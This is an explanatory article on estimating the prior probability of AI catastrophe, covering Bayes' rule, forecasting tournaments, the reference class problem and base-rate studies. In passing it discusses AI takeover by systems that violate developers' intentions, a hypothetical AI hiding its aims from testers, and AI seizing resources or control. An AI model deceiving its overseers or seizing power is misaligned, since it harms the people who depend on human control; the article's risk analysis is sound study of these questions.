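# Can reference classes and symmetry arguments fix a prior probability of AI catastrophe?

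## What a prior about AI catastrophe is

A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering some body of evidence. Anyone who wants to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or permanently take control away from it, has to start from one. People in the AI field call the resulting estimates "p(doom)". For years few outsiders had heard the term, until a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, spread online in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more.

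For a few dangers, we can calculate a probability from theory. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size grows, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop, or of how governments and companies will handle it. Without one, there are two candidates for setting a starting probability of catastrophe. The first is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred, though any event belongs to many classes of past cases. The second is an argument from symmetry, which usually relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that alternatives get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

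### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A prior is a person's credence before a given body of evidence, and a posterior is their credence after it. Whether a credence is a prior or a posterior therefore depends on the evidence in question. A forecaster who publishes an estimate of 5% has drawn on what they know about AI, so the 5% is a posterior relative to that knowledge and a prior relative to next year's discoveries. Readers cannot tell directly from a published estimate what credence the forecaster started with.

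Bayes' rule links prior and posterior. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a credence of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). It also needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose testers catch an AI system hiding its aims, and this discovery is ten times as likely if AI catastrophe lies ahead as if it doesn't. Someone with a prior of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 99, a posterior of about 9%. Someone else starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and ends at 10 to 9, about 53%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, and neither has made a mistake, but the second person's odds are eleven times the first's both before and after the discovery.

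Under this rule, a prior of exactly 0 is also strange to hold, because zero odds stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. Evidence can't change a prior of exactly 1 either.

In most of science the choice of prior matters little, because researchers can keep updating on new data. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about threats to civilisation or human survival and concluded that researchers cannot rely on such updating for these threats, because evidence is sparse. This makes priors "disproportionately important".

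### Which event, by when, and given what

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Humans could permanently lose control without going extinct. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a takeover in which AI systems that egregiously violate their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Given such a takeover, Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction within the following 300 years at around 25%, and expects about half of the people then living to die. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the 25% is only a rough guess. A person who gives takeover a 20% chance and accepts that guess would give extinction by that route a 5% chance, and could honestly report either figure as their p(doom).

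Another source of confusion is whether an estimate assumes that anyone builds advanced AI at all. If AI catastrophe requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the work of skilled professionals, then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, given AGI) × P(AGI).

Two people may agree that AGI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe this century but disagree about whether it will arrive in time. If one gives its arrival an 80% chance and the other 20%, their unconditional estimates of catastrophe are 8% and 2%. This source of disagreement shrinks as AGI's arrival looks more certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert on a standing panel saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

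### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most elaborate exercise of its kind. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or related subjects. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mainly about geopolitics and economics. Over four stages they worked in teams, revised their individual forecasts and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. A forecast for 2100 can't be checked soon enough for a prize to motivate the forecaster, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer.

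Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
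| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Changing only the date changes the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by a factor of 3,800. Asking about the death of a tenth of humanity instead of extinction raises the experts' median for 2100 from 3% to 12%. Neither question covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the extinction medians are best read as lower bounds on the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole.

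After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The wording may explain part of the rise, because the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause.

Members of each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold difference.

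After four months of argument, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians looking for evidence that was hard to find, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where embarrassing feedback was decades away.

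In odds, the experts' 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. By Bayes' rule, a typical superforecaster would have needed to meet arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of about eight to reach the typical expert's view. Evidently they either met no arguments that strong or did not recognise them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such forecasts largely reflect the priors people bring to the debate. That is plausible, but the medians are not enough to show it, since people who start from the same prior and read the evidence differently will also end up far apart.

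The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work on the disagreement jointly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the "skeptical" ones gave 0.12%.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found two reasons in the full report to be cautious about the tournament's numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And when the researchers asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their answers were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the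 team, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less prone to it. If even a small part of the effect carries over to them, the format of the question influenced medians like 0.38%.

We cannot yet tell from track records which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. These results do not show that the experts are also better guides on extinction, because across all the resolved questions, individual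 accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

More questions are also unlikely to help much with the smallest probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show, under a standard scoring rule, that this forecaster does worse than one who reports the true probabilities.

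### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the most recent panel of the same kind, from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

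In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% probability to deaths on the same scale by 2100, without assuming anything about the pace of progress. That figure is only loosely comparable with those last numbers, because the panels consist of different people. Still, the median expert's figure has not visibly risen, even on the assumption of rapid progress, after four years in which AI beat most forecasts.

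Much higher numbers are easy to find, but most of them concern a different event. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and may then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if no new safety measures were taken, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, or a financial loss above $100 billion with no deaths. The institute's panel gave at most 1% by 2030 to an event that kills some 800 million people. The two groups may hardly disagree, although their numbers would seem to conflict if both were reported as the chance of AI catastrophe.

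The largest survey comes closer to asking about AI catastrophe itself. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction, using four differently worded questions, not all of which set a deadline. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of AI "doom", from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen, through 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Grey and Segerie warn that many of these people give no time period, and that "doom" may mean extinction, disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Unless the event and the period are specified, such estimates are expressions of attitude more than credences.

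### What a method could achieve

A method for choosing priors can succeed to different degrees. The strongest result would be a single credence that everyone who accepts the method's premises has to start from. A weaker but still valuable result would be to narrow the range by excluding some credences that informed people actually hold. The weakest would be to rule out only the extremes, such as Andreessen's 0% and Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

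*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of someone about to roll a die after seeing only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The unseen sides could hold anywhere from no stars to three, so the chance of rolling a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6. Getting a single number from these observations requires an assumption, for instance that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, which gives 1/3. That assumption may be sensible, but someone could reject it without misreading the die. They could instead keep the whole range as their state of belief, which philosophers call imprecise credence.

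The tournament's results give a rough standard for judging arguments about the prior probability of AI catastrophe. After months of reading one another's arguments, the middle half of its AI experts still gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 ranging from 0.25% to 12%. A base rate or symmetry argument consistent with that whole range might still correct Andreessen's and Yampolskiy's estimates, but it would give the experts within the range no reason to change theirs.

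## Why one event has many base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Every event belongs to many reference classes, and the outcome is more frequent in some than in others.

Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* gives an example. Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Of the people in the building's south-facing apartments, 60% own a car. Of the people on the third floor, 40% do. Nobody has counted the car owners in the third floor's south-facing apartments, so it is unclear whether the probability that Robert owns a car should be 60%, 40% or some other number.

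*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines the problem using P(F | S), the frequency of an outcome F among the members of a class S. The problem arises when someone belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and P(F | S₁) ≠ P(F | S₂). More careful counting would not help with Robert, because 60% and 40% are both correct. We want a probability for Robert alone, and sampling can't supply one, since there is only one Robert and he either owns a car or doesn't.

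### From Venn to Reichenbach

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. In the mild form of the problem, the classes are nested. A man is also a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal, and we could in principle look up the death rate for each. Members of narrower classes resemble him more closely, so Venn recommended narrowing the class until the loss of cases outweighs the gain in resemblance.

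The problem is severe when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that the climate of Madeira harms nine in ten English people who move there, but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. These statistics don't settle whether John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, should go. Both can be true whether nearly all English people with tuberculosis die in Madeira or nearly all recover. Most of us would say that Smith's tuberculosis matters more to his health than his being English, and Venn agreed, but he pointed out that this is medical knowledge from outside the statistics.

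Venn noted that an insurance company could charge Smith either the rate for English people or the rate for people with tuberculosis, and its books would balance in the long run as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. That long-run balance doesn't help Smith, who has only one life to insure. Someone who wants the probability of AI catastrophe is in Smith's position, because they are also asking about a single case.

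Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, turned Venn's advice into a rule. The blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. We could estimate the man's chance of dying from the death rate among forty-year-old men or among tuberculosis patients. Reichenbach thought it obvious that we should use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". Thorn reports that, when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the people who belong to both, Reichenbach held that the only solution is to collect those data.

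### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule works well for life insurance, where a company can narrow a class several times and still have thousands of cases. But each further detail about a person narrows the class, and enough details leave a class with one member. Thorn points out that the frequency in such a class is always 0 or 1, and before the event we don't know which. The rule requires us to stop narrowing while the statistics are still reliable, but it doesn't specify how many cases that takes. A statistician who stops at 500 cases and one who stops at 50 can both follow the rule and report different base rates.

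The narrowest reference class for AI catastrophe is humanity's development of advanced AI. It has one member, and nobody knows its outcome. A forecaster who wants statistics has to widen the class, and can do so in many directions. AI has never wiped out humanity, so to get a base rate above zero, the forecaster also has to count something else as the outcome, such as the extinction of an animal species or the defeat of an army.

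Occasionally the missing data can be worked out. Roth and Tolbert describe a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert present this as a case with no data on the narrowest class, Canadian Scouts, but the totals imply that Alfred paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, and only ten paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. If eleven people had paid, the totals would not settle whether he was one of them.

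Thorn thinks that we can often draw a reasonable conclusion even without such luck. The proposal is to form every pair of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keep the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert, paired with himself, is among them. If the frequencies in the two original classes are r₁ and r₂, the share of car-owning pairs is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

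For Robert this gives 0.24/0.48, or 50%. Thorn argues that a version of Reichenbach's rule favours the class of pairs because it is more specific than either original class.

The formula amounts to multiplying the odds from the two classes, which seems sensible when the odds are near even but doubtful when the outcome is rare. Suppose an event belongs to two classes, each with a base rate of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9 in each, so the formula gives odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. But suppose the outcome occurs in 1% of cases in the wider population. Membership of either class then raises the odds elevenfold, from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 9. Someone who treats the two memberships as independent pieces of evidence will multiply by eleven twice and arrive at 55%. Both calculations use the same two base rates, but the second also uses the rate in the wider population, and choosing that population means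 choosing a third reference class.

The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, proposed a more principled place to stop narrowing. A class is homogeneous with respect to an outcome if no property, discovered or not, divides it into parts where the probability of the outcome differs. The third-floor residents would be homogeneous with respect to car ownership if it were equally common among the old and the young, those facing north and those facing south, and so on for every property.

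Homogeneity describes the reference class we want, but it doesn't help us find one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that we get homogeneous classes by grouping together all the combinations of characteristics that give the outcome the same probability. This requires already knowing the probabilities. Roth and Tolbert observe that no one can verify homogeneity from finite data, because the requirement covers every possible way of dividing the class.

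There may also be no useful homogeneous class to find. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa*, discusses the view that the only homogeneous classes are trivial ones, such as those in which every member has the attribute. If the world is deterministic, some difference always separates the patients who will die from those who will live, so a homogeneous class gives a probability of 0 or 1, as a class with one member does. According to *Objective Homogeneity Relativized*, Salmon also considered a more radical objection, that nobody can coherently assert that a class in a statistical generalisation is homogeneous.

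Another approach is to choose cases that resemble the present one in whatever causes the outcome. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* argues for causal relevance on the ground that a property can help predict an outcome without helping to explain it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. This distinction hardly matters for forecasting tomorrow's weather, but it matters much more in new circumstances, where a correlation from old cases may break down while the underlying causes continue to operate.

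Causal knowledge can rank reference classes. Roth and Tolbert retell an experience of the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she may have been relying on a real frequency. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. Anyone who knows that uniforms identify staff can see that she should have used the class of people at the club who were not wearing one.

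People disagree about what would cause an AI catastrophe, so they choose different reference classes. Someone who thinks the danger depends on how well institutions manage a new technology will look at earlier technologies. Someone who thinks it depends on a contest between more and less capable agents will look at species or armies. Both are choosing cases they think are causally similar to AI. The main attraction of a base rate was that it would supply a prior without a detailed theory of AI, but choosing a class this way requires at least the outline of one.

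### Hájek's argument

Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities simply are frequencies. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that their own theories faced it too. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. The classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability all have versions that restrict which probability a person may assign to an event.
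2. Those versions impose the restriction relative to something that can vary, much as a frequency varies with the class.
3. Other versions avoid the problem, but only by giving up the restriction.
4. Without it, a theory leaves obscure why probability should guide belief and action.

It follows that any theory of probability informative enough to guide us has a reference class problem.

Premise 2 needs separate support for each interpretation of probability. On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event occurs, and that share depends on how we divide up the cases. On the logical view, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence we include. On the propensity view, a probability is a set-up's tendency to produce an outcome, such as a coin-tossing machine's tendency to produce heads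 half the time. If the set-up has to be repeatable, we must decide which of its features a repetition preserves, for example whether the set-up that may kill Smith includes his nationality or only his illness.

Subjectivists hold that probabilities are credences. If they add that credences should match known frequencies, they have to specify which frequencies, and so they face the same problem that Reichenbach's patient raises.

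The versions in premise 3 avoid the reference class problem, but they give little guidance on what probability to assign. Some propensity theorists include the entire state of the world in the set-up. That leaves no reference class to choose, but nobody can observe the same state of the world twice to find out what it tends to produce. Strict subjectivists avoid the problem by asking only that a person's credences obey the laws of probability, so they permit a credence of 0.01% in AI catastrophe as readily as one of 90%.

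Strict subjectivists can reject premise 4. They may say that consistency is a real constraint and that, together with Bayes' rule, it gives people a way to revise their beliefs. This is a fair defence of subjectivism as a theory of rational belief, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped a base rate would single out a prior, because strict subjectivists agree that consistency alone won't do so.

Hájek also distinguished two questions within the reference class problem. One is metaphysical: what *is* the probability that John Smith will die this year? Hájek argues that this question is incomplete, like asking how far away Lyon is without saying from where. He treats conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as basic, whereas textbooks usually define it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Smith has one probability of dying given that he is English and another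 given that he has tuberculosis. These don't conflict, and there need not be an unconditional probability of his death as well.

The other question, an epistemological one, is which of these probabilities Smith should rely on when he decides whether to sail for Madeira. Hájek conceded that this problem remains. Smith can't look up a frequency for the probability given everything he knows, because everything he knows fits only one person. He will need a prior to arrive at a number.

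### Replies that depend on many predictions

Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem is insoluble for a single case, but they show that it shrinks when people make many predictions. For example, a hospital might have two statistical models that predict which patients will return within 12 weeks. Both fit the records in every class that anyone has checked, yet they give clearly different probabilities for many patients. Roth and Tolbert propose treating the patients on whom the models disagree as a new reference class.

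The hospital collects the patients for whom the first model's figure is much higher. If that figure averages 30% for this group and the second model's averages 10%, at least one model must be off by ten percentage points or more, whatever share of these patients returns. The hospital corrects that model and looks for the next large group on which the two differ. Each correction reduces a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. By then the models rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that it would take on the order of 34,000 cases to bring two fairly accurate models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

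This approach improves on Venn's insurance company, which could balance its books with either table but couldn't reconcile the two. It requires a large group of cases where the rival predictions differ and the outcomes are known. Two people who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about a single case, and its outcome will come too late to help them settle which of them is right.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and denies that the reference class problem is a problem. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a choice of features and a way of turning them into a number. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they had looked at women with the same genetic mutation. Other doctors might have used other features and reached another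 figure. Höltgen holds that neither figure would be the true risk, because there is no true risk. Even choosing a class doesn't settle the number, since two mortality tables for the same class can differ. This is a difficulty for Hájek's suggestion that we were looking for the conditional probability.

Höltgen asks instead whether a method is calibrated, meaning that its predictions for a set of events add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose getting wet without an umbrella is three times as bad as carrying one for nothing. Someone with calibrated rain forecasts should take the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25%, and no other threshold will do better over many days. People can choose whichever method they expect to be calibrated on the events they care about.

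That solves the problem for decisions about umbrellas, but not for a single event, because calibration over a large set of predictions barely constrains any one of them. If a forecaster's 500 probabilities add up to 100 and 100 of the events occur, changing one probability from 1% to 30% would raise the total only to 100.29, and nobody could notice the difference. Höltgen concedes much of this, saying that people who face only a few grave decisions can't hope for calibration, though a good record still gives some reason to trust the next prediction. Höltgen suggests more caution in such cases, and imprecise predictions as a way to model it.

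### The outside view

Psychologists have a practical argument for using base rates even while these problems remain unsolved. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished an "inside view", in which people forecast a project from its plan and particular circumstances, from an "outside view", in which they look at how similar projects went. Kahneman had once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum, whose members all expected to finish within about two and a half years. One member, an expert on curricula, shared this optimism despite knowing how similar projects had gone. When Kahneman asked about comparable teams, the expert recalled that around 40% had never finished and that none had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

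Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, similarly advises forecasters to begin with a base rate and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case. This is good advice for the questions on which Tetlock and others have tested it, many of which have an obvious reference class or several that give similar base rates. Kahneman's case was also like this, since nobody on his team had a rival class of curriculum projects to suggest.

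People arguing about AI use rival reference classes. One person cites new technologies whose critics wrongly predicted disaster, another cites species that died out when a more capable competitor arrived, and a third cites earlier predictions of the end of the world. People in online debates call this "reference class tennis". Counting cases can't settle the dispute, because each person may have counted correctly, and a person's choice of class usually reflects an inside view of what makes AI dangerous or safe.

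Averaging is one way to combine the proposed classes, but the result depends on who lists them. Someone who lists electricity, railways and vaccines as three classes gives technology three times the weight it would have as one. The outside view still somewhat limits cherry-picking, because anyone who proposes a class has to count its failures as well as its successes. It can reveal that someone is ignoring an unwelcome class, but not how much weight that class deserves.

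The last resort is to trust people who have forecast other things well. Suppose a forecaster's predictions are too high by 20 percentage points on average across a large population of questions. Höltgen calculates that fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 of those questions would show an average error of less than five points. A good record on 500 questions is therefore strong evidence about the forecaster's accuracy on the rest of the population, if the 500 are a fair sample of it.

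Superforecasters earned their records on short-range political and economic questions, and it is not obvious that human extinction by 2100 belongs in the same class. Tetlock's earlier research found that even on political questions, experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Höltgen cites research on weather forecasting which found that even inexperienced forecasters can be well calibrated, except when their predictions are extreme. Most forecasts of extinction are extreme because the probabilities they give are so low.

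There is little direct evidence on how well people forecast events without precedent. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI's chances at the mathematical Olympiad, but one miss doesn't show that they underestimate the chances of new things in general. To find out, researchers could gather many predictions of events that had never happened before and score them together. But that collection would be another reference class, and a very mixed one, because it would include both the first moon landing and failed prophecies of the apocalypse.

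## Base rates that have been calculated for AI catastrophe

Naming a reference class for AI catastrophe is easier than calculating its base rate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff calculated dozens of base rates, from the extinction of giant mammals to the recall of meat, and combined them into a prior. The main result is a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070.

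Freitas-Groff calls this a rough, non-academic exercise that needed many subjective judgements, and offers the figures as a starting point. Nobody seems to have repeated it on the same scale.

Five reference classes supplied estimates of extinction:

| Reference class | Outcome | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | Other species die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
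| Known extinction threats | Humans die out | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% |
| Earlier technologies | Humans die out | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Eight billion people die | 0 | 0.52% | 0.072% |
| Product defects | A product has a serious or fatal defect | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.3% |

These estimates are conditional on superhuman AI arriving and cover the first fifty years after it does. A fifty-year period ending in 2070 would have started in 2020, so the 2070 date in the headline is only approximate.

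### Half the megafauna

The highest estimates are based on what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, about half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths and ground sloths) died out. If AI affects humans as humans affected these animals, the base rate is about 50%.

But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. The average across all eight is 50% / 8, or 6.25%. Primates in general are also fairly intelligent, and dividing 50% by their about 450 species gives 0.11%. The calculations use the same fossils and differ only in the class of intelligent newcomers.

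The result also depends on which victims we count, and on whether we count species or genera, the groups into which biologists sort related species:

| Victims | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.076% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

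The largest number in this table is about 1,900 times the smallest.

Dividing by 450 treats a marmoset as being as good a stand-in for superhuman AI as a human, which is hard to defend. Other species are still worth considering because they can test an idea that many arguments about AI start from, that greater intelligence brings power over others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Intelligence alone evidently isn't enough, so anyone who uses the 50% figure needs a view about what else made humans dangerous and whether AI will have it. Freitas-Groff thinks humans are probably the most useful case, and notes that the one species responsible for mass extinctions is also the most intelligent.

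The 50% figure has other weaknesses. It is the share of species that died out after a single event, the arrival of humans, so the fates of mammoths and ground sloths were hardly independent trials. It also counts every species that disappeared in the period, whatever the cause. Koch and Barnosky reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that humans set off the extinctions in many parts of the world but that a changing climate added to them. They attributed most of the losses in Eurasia to climate.

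The speed of humans' arrival also seems to have mattered. In the Americas and Australia, where humans appeared suddenly, 62–80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer. Someone who expects AI to advance suddenly could reasonably prefer the higher figures, but that expectation comes from a theory of AI.

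Other human species may be a closer match than mammoths, since they competed with our ancestors for the same food and territory. The genus *Homo* contains about 18 species, and modern humans may have driven one of them, the Neanderthals, to extinction, which would make the base rate 1 in 18, or 5.6%. But it is unclear how many of the others died out because of us, and some interbred with our ancestors. In a later online dispute about a bet on AI, one person rejected the typical lifespan of mammal species as a guide to human extinction, because almost none of the last million years involved significant technology. They proposed using the fate of these other human species as the guide instead.

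### Inventions, incidents and recalls

The most obvious reference class for AI is new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. A base rate of 0% would be far too confident, so Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives an estimate of 1/(2n + 2) after n inventions without an extinction. Here n is the number of past inventions that would have looked like extinction threats to people at the time. Counting broad categories of such inventions gives an estimate of 5%, which implies nine categories. Counting individual inventions gives 0.61%, which implies about 81. A third method infers the number from the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening, and gives 6.3%, or about seven inventions. There are no extinctions under any of these definitions, so the estimate depends entirely on n and the prior.

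A clean record also doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If each of nine categories had carried a 40% chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving all nine would have been 0.6⁹, or about 1%, so Freitas-Groff treats 40% as an upper bound. With 81 inventions, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 5.5%.

For AI systems so far, the study uses a database of AI incidents. Few of these involved deaths, and Freitas-Groff thinks fewer than ten is the most reasonable count. Extrapolating from so few cases to eight billion deaths requires choosing a probability distribution. Normal distributions, whose tails fall off very fast, gave a probability of zero. Pareto distributions, whose tails fall off more slowly, gave as much as 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.52% over fifty years. (The study's fifty-year summary shows 0.10%, apparently the ten-year figure.) None of the distributions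 passed a statistical test of fit. The choice of distribution therefore determined the answer, and Freitas-Groff considers this class uninformative about extinction.

Base rates for product defects depend heavily on which outcome is counted. About 58.5% of car models face a recall within fifty years, and about 1.4% of new drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The study's estimate of the chance that meat kills someone because of a defect is about two in ten billion. The data on cars and meat don't show whether a catastrophic flaw in AI would be as common as car recalls or as rare as deaths from defective meat.

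The class of known extinction threats includes nuclear war, engineered pathogens and asteroids. Since humans have never gone extinct, researchers estimated the probabilities from models and smaller events. Freitas-Groff uses these estimates because superhuman AI is another thing that people argue could kill everyone, and because they indicate how hard it is to kill everyone by any means. The estimates are probably too low for AI, because an AI system with goals might hunt down survivors, which an asteroid can't do. They could also be too high, since researchers have studied asteroids and pandemics more thoroughly than they have been able to study superhuman AI.

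### Losing control without dying out

AI catastrophe also includes the permanent loss of human control, which the study does not estimate directly. Its closest estimates are of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. Freitas-Groff bases some of these on social organisations, since governments and corporations combine many minds and can do things that no individual can. Corporations own about 54% of the world's assets, governments own about 9%, and nearly everyone is a citizen of some state. Together with figures on intelligent species, automation and transformative inventions, these give a range of 5% to 60% for AI's share of resources, with averages of 16% and 26% depending on the method.

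Freitas-Groff suggests that the risk of an existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, lies between the range for extinction and the range for control. That is a reasonable guess, but the two ranges measure different things, and a 20% share of resources doesn't imply a 20% chance of catastrophe. AI systems could manage most of the economy and still follow human instructions, as a company's software does now. They could also control a modest share and use it to seize the rest.

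### Two ways to average

To combine the classes into one number, Freitas-Groff gave most weight to intelligent species, less to known extinction threats, and far less to the others. The weighted arithmetic mean of the fifty-year estimates is 3.75%, more than a hundred times the weighted geometric mean of the same estimates, which is 0.032%.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average of the probabilities:

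(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff first converts each probability into odds, written o, then multiplies them together and takes the nth root:

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which one expert assigns an event a probability of 1% and another assigns it 10%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds, 1/99 and 1/9, is about 1/30, which converts to a probability of 3.2%.

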